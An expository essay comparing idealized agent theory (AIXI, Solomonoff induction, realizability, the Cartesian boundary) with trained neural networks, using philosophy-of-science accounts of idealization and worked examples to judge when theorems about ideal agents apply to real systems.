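# Idealizations that separate agent theory from trained neural networks

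## The ideal agent and the trained network

Agent theory defines an agent mathematically by its beliefs, goals and decision rule, then proves what such an agent does. Its best-known example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Today's AI systems are instead trained networks, which are neural networks whose parameters, often many billions of numbers, come from gradient descent. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters step by step to lower a loss or raise a reward. Nobody wrote down the beliefs or goals of such a network, and most theorems about agents start from assumptions that no network satisfies exactly. Researchers still use those theorems to predict how advanced AI will behave, so it matters which assumptions a proof can do without.

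### The interaction loop

Most of agent theory uses the same model of how an agent interacts with its environment, which Leike (2016) sets out formally in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Time is divided into discrete steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the record of all past actions, observations and rewards.

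A woman who has just moved to a new town is an example of an agent. Every morning she goes to work by bus or bicycle (the action), sees the traffic and the weather (the observation), and gains or loses a few minutes (the reward).

- A *policy* is a rule that maps everything observed and done so far to a probability for each next action. Hers might be "cycle, unless yesterday's ride was wet".
- The *environment* is whatever produces observations and rewards in response to actions: here the roads, the timetable and the sky.
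- The *hypothesis class* is the set of possible environments that a learner can consider. Suppose hers has three members: the bus runs late on Mondays, it runs late in the rain, or it runs late at random one day in five.
- The *prior* is the weight that each hypothesis has before any data. She might give one half to rain and a quarter to each of the others. Bayes's rule then moves weight, morning by morning, towards the hypotheses that predicted what happened.
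- *Regret* is the reward lost by learning, compared with a stated benchmark. For her it is the minutes she loses against a neighbour who knew the habits of the bus from the start.

Suppose the real cause of the delays is a level crossing that closes for freight trains. None of her three hypotheses is true, and no amount of evidence will lead her to that cause. Theorists rule this case out by assuming *realizability*, which means that the true environment is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior weight. Leike states this assumption explicitly and considers it weak as long as the class is large enough, for instance all environments that a computer program could simulate.

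### AIXI, symbol by symbol

AIXI has that very large class. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for it. Each program represents a possible environment, which takes in the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ and outputs observations and rewards $o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m$. The last sum adds the weights of all programs whose output matches a given sequence of observations and rewards. A program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight.

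These weights come from the *Solomonoff prior*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s for predicting sequences:

$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $x*$ means any output that begins with the string $x$. If $U$ reads fair coin flips as its program, $M(x)$ is the probability that its output starts with $x$. Short programs dominate the sum, so a string of one million ones, which has a short program, has a high probability. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself, so its probability is close to zero. AIXI uses the same weighting with actions added as inputs.

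The square bracket holds the rewards from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$ of the agent's life. Sums and maxima alternate to its left. Each sum averages over the observations and rewards that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action once they have come. They alternate because a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. A chess program searches through moves and replies in much the same way, except that a deliberate opponent chooses the replies, whereas AIXI takes a weighted average over what might come next. The $\arg\max$ returns the first action of the best plan.

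The formula has no separate term for learning. Programs that would have printed a different past drop out of the last sum, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. This is Bayes's rule applied to deterministic programs; Hutter covers noisy environments by treating them as mixtures of deterministic ones. Exploration needs no separate term either, because, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, an action likely to reduce uncertainty about the environment can lead to more reward later, and that reward is already included in the average.

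Suppose, for example, that only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and that one step remains. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer gives 0 for left and 5 for right, the expected reward is 0.89 for left and 0.56 for right, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program instead gave 10 for right, the expected reward for right would be 1.11, and AIXI would go right even though the more probable program gives no reward for it.

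Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, though another agent may do better in any particular environment. AIXI's performance therefore depends heavily on the prior, which varies with the choice of $U$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a "dogmatic" choice under which AIXI starts with a strong belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. Leike concludes from results of this type that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

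The formula also shows four idealizations in agent theory. The first is realizability, because the sum includes every program, and so includes the true environment if that environment is computable. The second is a known hypothesis class, because writing the formula requires fixing $U$, which determines the hypotheses and their weights. The third is unbounded computation. The sum has infinitely many terms and some of the programs never halt, so no algorithm evaluates AIXI's formula exactly. The fourth is an explicit utility function, given by the reward terms in the bracket, which assigns each outcome a number that the agent prefers to be higher.

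The fifth idealization, the *Cartesian boundary*, is that nothing passes between agent and environment except the actions that go into $U$ and the observations and rewards that come out. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate it with Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and never has to think about himself as part of the game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. The boundary accurately describes a program that plays chess or Go, as Leike notes, but a real-world agent is often part of its environment, which also runs the agent's computations. Demski and Garrabrant find the same separation throughout the leading theories of rational agency.

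### How a trained network comes about

A language model starts as a network with random parameters $\theta$. It takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and compute the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is small when the network gave a high probability to the token $x_t$ that in fact followed the earlier text $x_{<t}$. Gradient descent works out in which direction each parameter should move to lower the loss, moves all of them a little, and repeats. The product is a predictor of text.

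In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described further training as the part that turns "a predictive text model into an AI assistant". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent example. The Chinese developer DeepSeek first fine-tunes separate specialist models, one for each domain. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The last stage, on-policy distillation, trains a model on text it generates itself, with other models as its teachers. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company kept to established algorithms and put nearly all its effort into synthetic tasks, reward signals and simulated environments for agents. It credits essentially all the gains to this material. Although this is the company's own assessment, it gives a fair idea of where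 the design work now goes.

To make an agent, developers place the network inside an ordinary program, often called a scaffold. The program passes the user's request to the network, carries out the tool calls the network writes (such as web searches or computer commands), and adds each result to the text the network reads next. Files and notes kept after a conversation ends serve as memory.

The interaction loop fits this arrangement well. Tool calls and replies are actions, tool results and messages are observations, and the text so far is the history, or as much of it as the network can take in. A network with its scaffold is therefore a policy in the exact sense of the theory. But AIXI's policy follows from a prior, a reward sum and a maximization that somebody wrote down, while a network's policy is whatever its parameters compute when training stops. AIXI also receives reward as an input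 and plans to get more of it. When a language model is trained, the reward goes instead to the algorithm that changes the parameters, and in ordinary use there is usually no reward.

So the designers write down an architecture, the data, a loss and a set of reward signals, but not beliefs, goals or a decision rule. The nearest thing to written goals is a document such as the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 and uses in training, though Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. The constitution is written in prose and does not assign a number to every outcome. Anthropic sets some absolute prohibitions in it but hopes mainly for good behaviour "to emerge from Claude's more holistic judgment and character".

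A network might come to resemble the ideal agent even if nobody designed it to. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter, argue that pretraining could count as a resource-bounded approximation of Solomonoff's universal predictor, one that improves with scale. Solomonoff's predictor is in effect a perfect compressor of data, and a network that lowers its prediction loss over internet-scale text also learns to compress. They call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and the compression argument covers only prediction, while AIXI also plans. They consider it an open question whether networks tuned by reinforcement learning pick up decision-making implicitly or whether scaffolds supply it. The resemblance is at present a conjecture about a limit, which is not enough to apply a theorem about AIXI to any particular network.

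### Two kinds of theorem

Some theorems concern an agent that runs a specified algorithm. Leike proves one about Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs (its posterior), acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If the true environment belongs to the countable class of environments the agent considers, the agent's expected reward converges to that of the best policy. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and future rewards are discounted suitably, regret grows more slowly than time, so average regret per step tends to zero. The proof relies on the algorithm throughout, so applying the result to a trained network would require showing that the network holds something like a posterior and samples from it, or at least behaves as though it did.

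Other theorems concern any agent with a stated property, whatever goes on inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume only competence. Their agent receives a goal made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences, and for every such goal it succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. From the agent's choices alone one can then compute an estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$ of the environment, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with error

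$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an even chance ($P = 0.5$) and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.075 at depth 100.

In the proof, the agent must try an action $n$ times in a given state, and it chooses between two goals: having the action lead to a chosen next state at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. Its first move commits it to one goal, and a competent agent mostly commits to the likelier one. As $k$ increases from zero, the agent's choice switches close to $nP$, where $P$ is the probability that the action leads to the chosen state. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals it can reach in a single step, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

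This second theorem requires no prior, no utility function and no particular architecture, which makes it the more promising model for claims about networks. It has idealizations of its own, though. The environment must be finite and unchanging, and every state must be reachable from every other, which fails as soon as an agent can delete a file for good. The original proof also needs a deterministic agent that observes everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both conditions; for agents that randomize, the price is that $\delta$ must be below one half and the estimate converges more slowly. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops another convenience, the explicit label that tells the agent which task or domain it faces, so that knowledge of the world has to sit in the agent's memory. Competence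 itself remains to be shown. It is at least something that experimenters can measure from outside, although a test samples some goals and the theorem's premise covers all of them up to depth $n$. (The proof uses only $n$ of them, which helps.)

Trained networks depart from each of the five idealizations. Realizability assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, but a network has a fixed number of parameters and acts in a world far larger than itself. AIXI sums over every program, while a network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes length penalties in training that set how many tokens a model uses for reasoning. The ideal agent has an explicit utility function, but a network's parameters contain none, since they result from training on a loss and many reward signals. The Cartesian boundary puts an agent's own workings beyond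 its reach, but a language-model agent runs on the same kind of computers that its tools can operate. Finally, the ideal agent has a known hypothesis class, with each hypothesis listed and weighted, but nobody has written out a network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn one function over others that fit the data equally well, which arises from architecture, data and optimizer together.

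## When a result about an ideal agent holds for a real one

Physicists also reason about systems that do not exist. They treat the Earth as a point when they calculate its path around the Sun, and they assume that the particles of an ideal gas exert no forces on one another. Both simplifications work well, so a false assumption is not in itself a reason to reject a result. Other simplifications failed, such as Einstein's model of a static universe and the mechanical aether through which light was once thought to travel, both mentioned in Luo and Chua's *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026). Philosophers of science have tried to work out what separates the simplifications that work from those that fail, and much of what they found applies to agent theory.

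### Kinds of idealization

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) treats idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into a theory. Two of the three kinds it describes matter most for agents.

*Galilean idealization* simplifies a problem to make it solvable now, with the aim of correcting the simplification later. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall without air resistance. He had no vacuum, so he reduced the resistance as much as he could and assumed that the result would be about the same. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, who gave the standard account in 1985, also used the example of Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which ignores relativity even though electrons in low orbits move at a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity in 1916. His version refined Bohr's energy levels and predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's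 spectrum, and it reduces to Bohr's for slow electrons. Luo and Chua conclude that Bohr's results did not essentially depend on leaving relativity out.

McMullin thought such corrections work only when the simple model already resembles the real structure of its target, so a model that keeps improving under correction is probably roughly right. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, finds this too easy a defense of idealization. A theorist can still try correcting a model to see whether it improves.

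*Minimalist idealization* leaves out whatever makes no difference to the phenomenon, with no plan to restore it later. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, give the example of Boyle's gas law, whose derivation assumes that molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure, including the collisions would not change the predictions.

The same assumption can be harmless for one agent and a serious problem for another. Assuming a Cartesian boundary leaves out nothing that matters about a chess program, but it leaves out a good deal about an agent that can type commands into a computer. Unbounded computation looks more like a Galilean idealization, since theorists know it is false and many hope to replace it with a realistic limit.

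In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan raise a difficulty with removing idealizations in science generally. Scientists seldom start from the full complexity of the world and simplify it. They usually start with a simple model and add to it. Agent theory fits this description closely, since Hutter did not arrive at AIXI by simplifying a language model, and so there are no simplifying steps to undo. Luo and Chua accept the point but still think that idealizations need checking. They propose comparing an idealized model with a *less* idealized one, and trusting the more idealized model where the two agree. For example, Sommerfeld's correction counted in favour of Bohr's model even though Sommerfeld also treated the proton as having no inner structure.

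Rohwer and Rice describe another kind of model, which need not resemble any particular system. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals compete in pairs for a resource worth $V$, and an injury subtracts $C$, which is more than $V$. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove makes a display and retreats if attacked. Two Hawks get $(V-C)/2$ each on average, a Hawk gets $V$ against a Dove, which gets nothing, and two Doves get $V/2$ each. The mixture is stable when both strategies do equally well, which happens when the share of Hawks is $V/C$, or one in five if $V=2$ and $C=10$.

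Biologists had commonly explained restraint in combat by selection for the good of the group, but the Hawk-Dove game shows that selection on individuals could also produce it. The game assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Making these details realistic would add nothing, because the claim is only about what could happen. Some results in agent theory also make only this kind of claim. For example, AIXI with a "dogmatic" prior shows that a perfect Bayesian planner can fail to learn. This refutes the claim that such planners always learn, whether or not any real system has such a prior.

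### Limits without an ideal system

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes approximations from idealizations. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the real system. An *idealization*, in Norton's narrower sense, is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. The distinction matters for anyone who hopes that networks come to resemble AIXI as they grow.

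His first example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. If $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ a friction coefficient, its speed after time $t$ is

$$v(t)=\frac{g}{k}\left(1-e^{-kt}\right)=gt-\frac{gkt^2}{2}+\cdots$$

Early in the fall, $v=gt$ is nearly correct. It can serve as an approximate description of the real body or as an exact description of an imaginary body falling through a vacuum. With $g=9.8$ and a drag constant of $k=0.1$, in metres and seconds, the formula gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, when the true speed is 9.3, and 98 after ten seconds, when the true speed is 62.

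Here the approximation and the ideal system agree, but they do not always. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, its surface-to-volume ratio approaches $3\pi/4$, about 2.36, but its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Using the cylinder's ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a value about 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the error. Sometimes there is no ideal system at all. The surface-to-volume ratio of a growing sphere tends to zero, but an infinitely large sphere is impossible, because its points would have to be infinitely far from its centre and no point in space is. Norton finds worse cases in physics, such as an infinite chain of masses joined by springs, which can start moving spontaneously, in violation of energy conservation, although no finite chain can.

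Even if larger and larger networks predict text more and more as Solomonoff's universal predictor would, they may not share its other properties. For example, the universal predictor is uncomputable, while every network in the series is computable. Similar caution applies to AIXI, which plans as well as predicts. A convergence argument has to concern the particular property that a theorem uses, and good prediction is weak evidence about other properties, such as how a network would trade a small reward now against a large one later.

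### Four questions for an assumption

Four questions help to decide whether a theorem about an ideal agent applies to a trained network.

1. Does the proof need the assumption?
2. Does the conclusion weaken gradually as the assumption fails?
3. Is there a weaker condition that networks could meet?
4. Can anyone check that a given network meets it?

Some assumptions simplify the work but are not needed for the result. Bohr often assumed circular orbits, but he noted that elliptical ones would not change the calculations for an atom with a single electron. Similarly, Richens and colleagues assumed determinism in their world-model theorem, and Cifuentes later found a proof that doesn't need it. Failing to find such a proof is only weak evidence that an assumption is necessary, since someone may find one later. A counterexample is stronger evidence, because it shows that the conclusion can be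 false without the assumption.

The second question depends on the conclusion as much as on the assumption. Imagine an ideal policy $\pi$ that never takes a certain harmful action. A network's policy $\hat\pi$ matches it exactly except on 1 input in 10,000, where the network always takes the harmful action. A standard way to measure the difference on an input $x$ is half the sum, over all actions $a$, of the gaps between the two policies' probabilities. This is 0 where the policies agree completely and 1 where they never choose the same action. Averaged over inputs it comes to

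$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\tfrac12\sum_a\left|\hat\pi(a\mid x)-\pi(a\mid x)\right|\right]=\frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000}\cdot 0+\frac{1}{10{,}000}\cdot 1=0.0001.$$

Suppose a network acts like the ideal agent except on 1 in 10,000 inputs, where it takes a harmful action that the ideal agent never takes. Averaged over inputs, the network is an excellent approximation. If each decision earns a reward between 0 and 1, the network loses at most 0.0001 per decision on average, so a theorem about average reward still holds almost exactly. The statement that the agent never takes the harmful action is false for the network, which will take it about 1,000 times a day if it makes 10 million decisions a day. A person who discovers one of the bad inputs can also cause the harm at will. In that case the relevant measure is the largest difference on any input, which is 1, rather than the average over ordinary inputs.

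Even the result about average reward depends on how bad a single decision can be. If one harmful action undoes the good of a million successful ones, and one decision in 10,000 is harmful, the expected loss per decision equals the value of 100 successes. A small average difference between the policies is then not reassuring.

Many theorems in agent theory bound an average, such as regret per step, but many of the safety claims people want to make are that an agent never takes a harmful action. A proof that a network's policy is close to an ideal one will therefore often support claims about average behavior but not these safety claims. These require a bound that holds on every input, or at least on every input where the harmful action is possible.

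The falling body also shows how a weaker condition can replace an exact one. No body in air meets the condition of a vacuum, but real bodies can meet the condition that $kt$ is small. The error is then roughly $kt/2$ of the true speed, which is 5% after one second in the example above. The competence condition of Richens and colleagues is comparable. Their error bound grows with the permitted shortfall $\delta$, so a reader can see how much error imperfect competence allows.

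A weaker condition is of little practical use if nobody can tell whether a network meets it. Experimenters could check Bohr's model against a value they had already measured, the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines. The model predicts this constant from the mass and charge of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant. Luo and Chua count the agreement between prediction and measurement as a main reason scientists adopted the model so early. Experimenters can check networks in some similar ways, for example by comparing a network's predictions with those of an exact Bayesian on problems small enough to compute both.

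Rare failures are much harder to check for. With the network above, a tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful action. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 30,000 inputs, or about 3 million if the network fails on one input in a million. Even then, a clean result would apply only to the kind of inputs the tester drew, and users of a deployed system will send other kinds.

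### The theory of second best

The four questions take assumptions one at a time, but removing a false assumption does not necessarily bring a theorem closer to the truth. Economists found a similar problem with markets. Under perfect competition and a number of other conditions, a market allocates resources efficiently. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, it is in general no longer desirable to meet the others. Economists had thought that a government that could not meet all the conditions should meet as many as possible.

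Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, revisits an example from the original article. A small country produces one good and imports two others, and the tariff on one import cannot be removed. Although it would be ideal to have no tariffs, abolishing the tariff on the second import is not generally best, because its best tariff depends on which goods people use together. Suppose the fixed tariff is on petrol and the other import is cars. People already buy too little petrol, and a subsidy on cars would lead them to buy more, so the best tariff on cars is below zero. If people instead use the second import with the domestic good, which they buy too much of, its best tariff is higher than the fixed one.

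An ideal agent has accurate beliefs and always takes the action that looks best given those beliefs. An agent that meets only the second condition can do worse than one that meets neither. Suppose a commuter is convinced that cycling to work takes 40 minutes, when it actually takes 20, and the bus takes 30. If she always acts on her beliefs, she will take the bus every day, lose ten minutes each way, and never find out. But if she cycles one morning on a whim, she will learn that cycling is faster. AIXI with a dogmatic prior is like the commuter who always takes the bus. Because it maximizes perfectly, it never tries the action that would show its belief to be false.

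Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, asks whether Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem proves that getting as close as possible to an unreachable ideal is not the best option. The doubt is reasonable, because a system that meets more of the ideal conditions is not necessarily closer to the ideal. If performance varies smoothly and every departure from the ideal is small, performance will be close to ideal. The theorem matters when one departure is large and permanent, as it is for a trained network, which will always be far smaller than the world it acts in.

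There is also an exception for parts of a system that do not affect one another. If two sectors of an economy are separate, a distortion in one gives no reason to change policy in the other. Lipsey accepts the logic but says he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases. The idealizations of agent theory do not look separate either. For instance, an agent with limited computation cannot consider every computable environment, so dropping unbounded computation makes realizability harder to keep. A theorem that drops one of the five idealizations and keeps the rest therefore may or may not describe trained networks better than the original, and someone has to show which.

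### The dispute over usefulness

Lipsey reports that economists' opinions of their theorems about ideal markets range from "highly relevant" to "totally irrelevant". Opinions about agent theory vary just as much, partly because its defenders want different things from it.

Demski and Garrabrant think the problems that arise for agents inside their environments show that current concepts of agency are confused, and that developers who build powerful systems with confused concepts will be poorly placed to understand those systems. They do not expect anyone to run the models they study, so on this view it is no objection that networks are not Bayesian reasoners with written-down goals. It is hard, though, to know when the work has succeeded. A clearer concept should eventually change what developers build or test. Until it does, outsiders have only the theorists' own judgement that they are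 less confused than before.

Cole Wyeth, who wrote the work on embeddedness failures with Hutter, wants a closer connection between the theory and real agents. He belongs to AIXI Labs, a safety organization that analyses risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and hopes to test the promising safeguards in agents built on language models. The group regards language models as the best known approximation to AIXI, though it does not want developers to train them to be more like it. It also believes that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods will move towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but admits this claim needs a more rigorous argument.

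The group has good reason to use such a general model. Much textbook theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. This makes the mathematics tractable but excludes the irreversible disasters that worry safety researchers. AIXI's environments include them. In terms of the four questions, the textbook assumption does not fail gradually, because a single trap is enough to make a long-run guarantee useless to an agent that falls into it.

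One objection to this programme is that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can, whereas developers use reward as a signal, chosen in the hope of producing the behaviour they want. They adjust the signal when it produces something else, and they have settled on methods under which it works reasonably well, such as pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on short tasks. A better approximation to AIXI would not answer this objection, because it would still be solving a different problem. The objection has less force for future agents that learn continually from reward over long periods, which AIXI Labs mainly has in mind.

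Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who develops a theory of agents based on learning theory, argues that theory should come before design. In an interview with Will Petillo, she gave as her main reason that nobody can safely extrapolate from experiments without a theory. A trend may hold across every system tested so far and then break, because behaviour changes abruptly at some level of capability or because developers switch to other algorithms. She adds that algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them before there are any data.

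She sees three ways her work could matter. Someone may develop a theory of deep learning that she can combine with her theory of agents. Researchers may invent new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they may reason by analogy, as the designers of deep Q-learning did. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, and the estimates provably converge to the right values under suitable conditions. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network. The proof no longer applies, but the method learned to play video games well. Reasoning by analogy can thus lead to a successful design, but it doesn't guarantee that the design will work.

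Critics answer that nobody has connected the theory of ideal agents to working systems, and that researchers would do better to build a science of deep learning from the systems that exist. Petillo asked Kosoy why researchers should not collect data on current systems, look for patterns, and revise the theory when it fails. She replied that the revision may come too late if the failure is catastrophic. But she conceded that nobody has mathematically described the property of real-world data that makes gradient descent succeed in practice. Its success must depend on some such property, because mathematicians can prove that it fails on some problems even when the network could represent the correct answer perfectly. She also said that her own kind of research had much less contact with experiments than some other theoretical work.

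Kosoy and the critics disagree less than they seem to, because the first of Kosoy's three routes needs the theory of deep learning that the critics want. They disagree mainly about what to do while that theory is missing. The critics have the stronger case on present networks, where a theorem about an ideal agent has to pass all four questions and experiments can often give an answer sooner. Kosoy has the stronger case on systems that nobody has built yet, because data about today's networks cannot by themselves show where a trend will break. But the theory will apply to those systems only if they meet its assumptions.

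## The assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses

Realizability rules out cases like that of the newcomer, whose three hypotheses about her late buses leave out the level crossing. A Bayesian learner has a countable class $\mathcal H$ of hypotheses and gives each $h$ in it a prior weight $w(h)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Realizability holds if the true environment $\mu$ is in $\mathcal H$ and $w(\mu)>0$. For a learner that uses no prior weights, realizability requires only that $\mu$ is in $\mathcal H$.

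A trained network is so much smaller than its world that the truth is almost certainly not among its hypotheses. The assumption can even be self-contradictory when the environment contains other learners. Some results still hold without it, and others hold in a weaker form.

### What prediction keeps

A Bayesian learner predicts with the weighted average of its hypotheses. The probability it gives to the first $n$ observations, $x_{1:n}$, is

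$$M(x_{1:n})=\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}w(h)\,h(x_{1:n})\;\ge\;w(h)\,h(x_{1:n}).$$

The inequality holds for every single $h$, because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln M(x_{1:n})\;\le\;-\ln h(x_{1:n})+\ln\frac{1}{w(h)}.$$

The left side is the learner's total log loss, the quantity that pretraining lowers in a language model. It exceeds the loss of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $\ln(1/w(h))$. If $h$ has a prior weight of 1/1000, the excess is at most 6.9 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). This limit applies to the total, so it is the same after ten observations as after ten million. The derivation requires no assumption about where the observations came from.

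Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of their current weights as the learner's trust in them. The learner shifts its trust towards the experts that have predicted better, so its predictions come to match a good expert's before the others have added much to its loss. The same holds for the predictor inside AIXI. A program of 1,000 bits has weight $2^{-1000}$, so the predictor's total log loss never exceeds that program's by more than 1,000 bits. A similar bound, set by program length, holds for every computable predictor, even in a world that no program describes.

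Realizability strengthens this comparison by guaranteeing that the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. If $h$ is the true environment, the expected excess loss is a sum with one term per step, and each term measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the true ones. The terms are never negative, and their sum over an infinite future is at most 6.9 nats in the example, so they must shrink towards zero. Without realizability, the predictions are only guaranteed to be about as good as those of the best hypothesis, which may be bad.

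### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose that a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two possibilities: heads has probability 1/4, or heads has probability 3/4. It starts with equal weights. A head is three times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4, and each tail divides them by three. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails the odds are

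$$\frac{\Pr(3/4\mid\text{flips})}{\Pr(1/4\mid\text{flips})}=3^{\,H-T}.$$

After $n$ flips of a fair coin, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so an imbalance of 100 is typical after 10,000 flips. If there are 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the odds favor a heads probability of 3/4 over 1/4 by $3^{100}$, or about $5\times10^{47}$, to one. The learner is practically certain that heads has probability 3/4, although only 50.5% of the flips were heads.

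This certainty does not last. The difference between the number of heads and tails is a random walk, which keeps returning to zero, and each time the odds between the two hypotheses are even again. Tails may then take the lead, and the learner will become just as certain of 1/4. The favoured hypothesis keeps switching forever, often after very long intervals. No later forecast improves on the learner's first, because the average of 1/4 and 3/4 is 1/2, the coin's true probability of heads.

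The log-loss bound holds throughout. Each hypothesis had a prior weight of 1/2, so the learner's total log loss is at most 0.69 nats higher than that of the better hypothesis. But over these 10,000 flips, the better hypothesis itself has a log loss about 1,380 nats higher than the true one. If someone now offers bets on heads that win \$1 or lose \$2, the learner values each bet at $0.75\cdot1-0.25\cdot2=0.25$ dollars and accepts. The true value is $0.5\cdot1-0.5\cdot2=-0.5$ dollars, so the learner loses 50 cents per flip on average.

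The false belief does less harm the closer the class comes to the truth. If the hypotheses are 0.49 and 0.51 instead of 1/4 and 3/4, the same flips give odds of about 55 to one. The learner is still about 98% sure of something false, but its forecast is wrong by only one percentage point. Predictions therefore get worse gradually as the class moves away from the truth, but confidence in a single hypothesis does not indicate whether it is true.

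Adding hypotheses does not necessarily help. Suppose the learner considers every possible bias from 0 to 1, and the coin lands in runs, each three times as long as the one before: one head, three tails, nine heads, and so on. At the end of a run, about three quarters of all flips so far have shown the side that has just come up, so the learner gives that side a probability of about 3/4 on the next flip, even though it will not appear again until the next run is over. The learner has infinitely many hypotheses, but they all treat the flips as independent.

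Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. The posterior can oscillate forever, and probabilities can be badly calibrated. Both happen in the coin example, where events with a stated probability of 75% happen half the time. Estimates of simple statistics such as a mean can be arbitrarily bad, as can estimates of latent variables, which the learner never observes directly. The learner may also get causes wrong.

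Good predictions can hide these last two failures. Suppose the freight trains that close the level crossing run mostly on Mondays. The newcomer will conclude that buses are late on Mondays, and her forecasts will be good. But she has no estimate of the latent variable (whether the barrier is down), and she is wrong about the cause. Her forecasts will fail when the railway moves its trains to Thursdays, and complaining to the bus company would not have fixed the Monday delays. For the same reason, a low prediction loss is weak evidence that a network correctly represents the hidden causes of its data.

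### Why acting needs more than predicting

A forecaster sees what happens whatever the forecast was, so every hypothesis can be scored at every step, but an agent sees only the result of the action it took. A commuter who never tries cycling may predict her bus rides perfectly and so have the lowest possible log loss, although cycling would be faster. The log-loss bound limits an agent's errors about what it observes, but not its errors about actions it hasn't tried.

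This is why results about AIXI's actions still need realizability. Demski and Garrabrant describe two such results. The first, which they consider almost trivial, is that AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior, because it is defined as the agent that maximizes that reward. The second is Leike's theorem about Thompson sampling, which applies if the environment behaves like some program with access to random numbers. When Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019, nobody knew whether AIXI performs well without such an assumption.

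The Thompson-sampling proof uses realizability to make sure that the agent never gives up on the truth. To keep trying the actions that are best in the true environment, the agent has to keep drawing that environment, so its posterior weight must not vanish. This weight is

$$w(\mu\mid x_{1:n})=w(\mu)\,\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})}.$$

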